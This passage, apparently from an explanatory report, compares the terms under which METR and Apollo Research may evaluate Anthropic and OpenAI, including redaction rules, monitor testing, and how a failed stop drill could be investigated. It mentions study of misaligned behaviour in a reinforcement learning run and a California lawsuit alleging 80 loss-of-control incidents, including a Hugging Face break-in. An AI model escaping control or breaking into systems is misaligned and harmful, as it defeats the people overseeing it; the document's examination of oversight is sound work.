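| Publication | No veto by Anthropic; METR may publicly question redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

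Anthropic's terms seem broad enough for METR to examine a stop drill, since they cover findings on incidents and on the company's practices. METR can't see the model's architecture, but that would hardly matter for a drill. The exclusion of customer data is a bigger limit, because it would keep METR from fully checking the logs of an incident in a product.

OpenAI's pilot is narrower. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes it as a first step but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader test of the monitors has only preliminary agreement, and its scope is undecided. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman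 had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

One of those terms would especially hinder an investigation of a failed stop. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo Research that staff had skipped a drill, and no record existed, OpenAI could keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo Research could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm some information and explain how this limits its conclusions.

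A court can demand more evidence than a voluntary evaluator can. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case proceeds, the state may be able to obtain internal records and question staff whom OpenAI would not have chosen for its assessors to interview.
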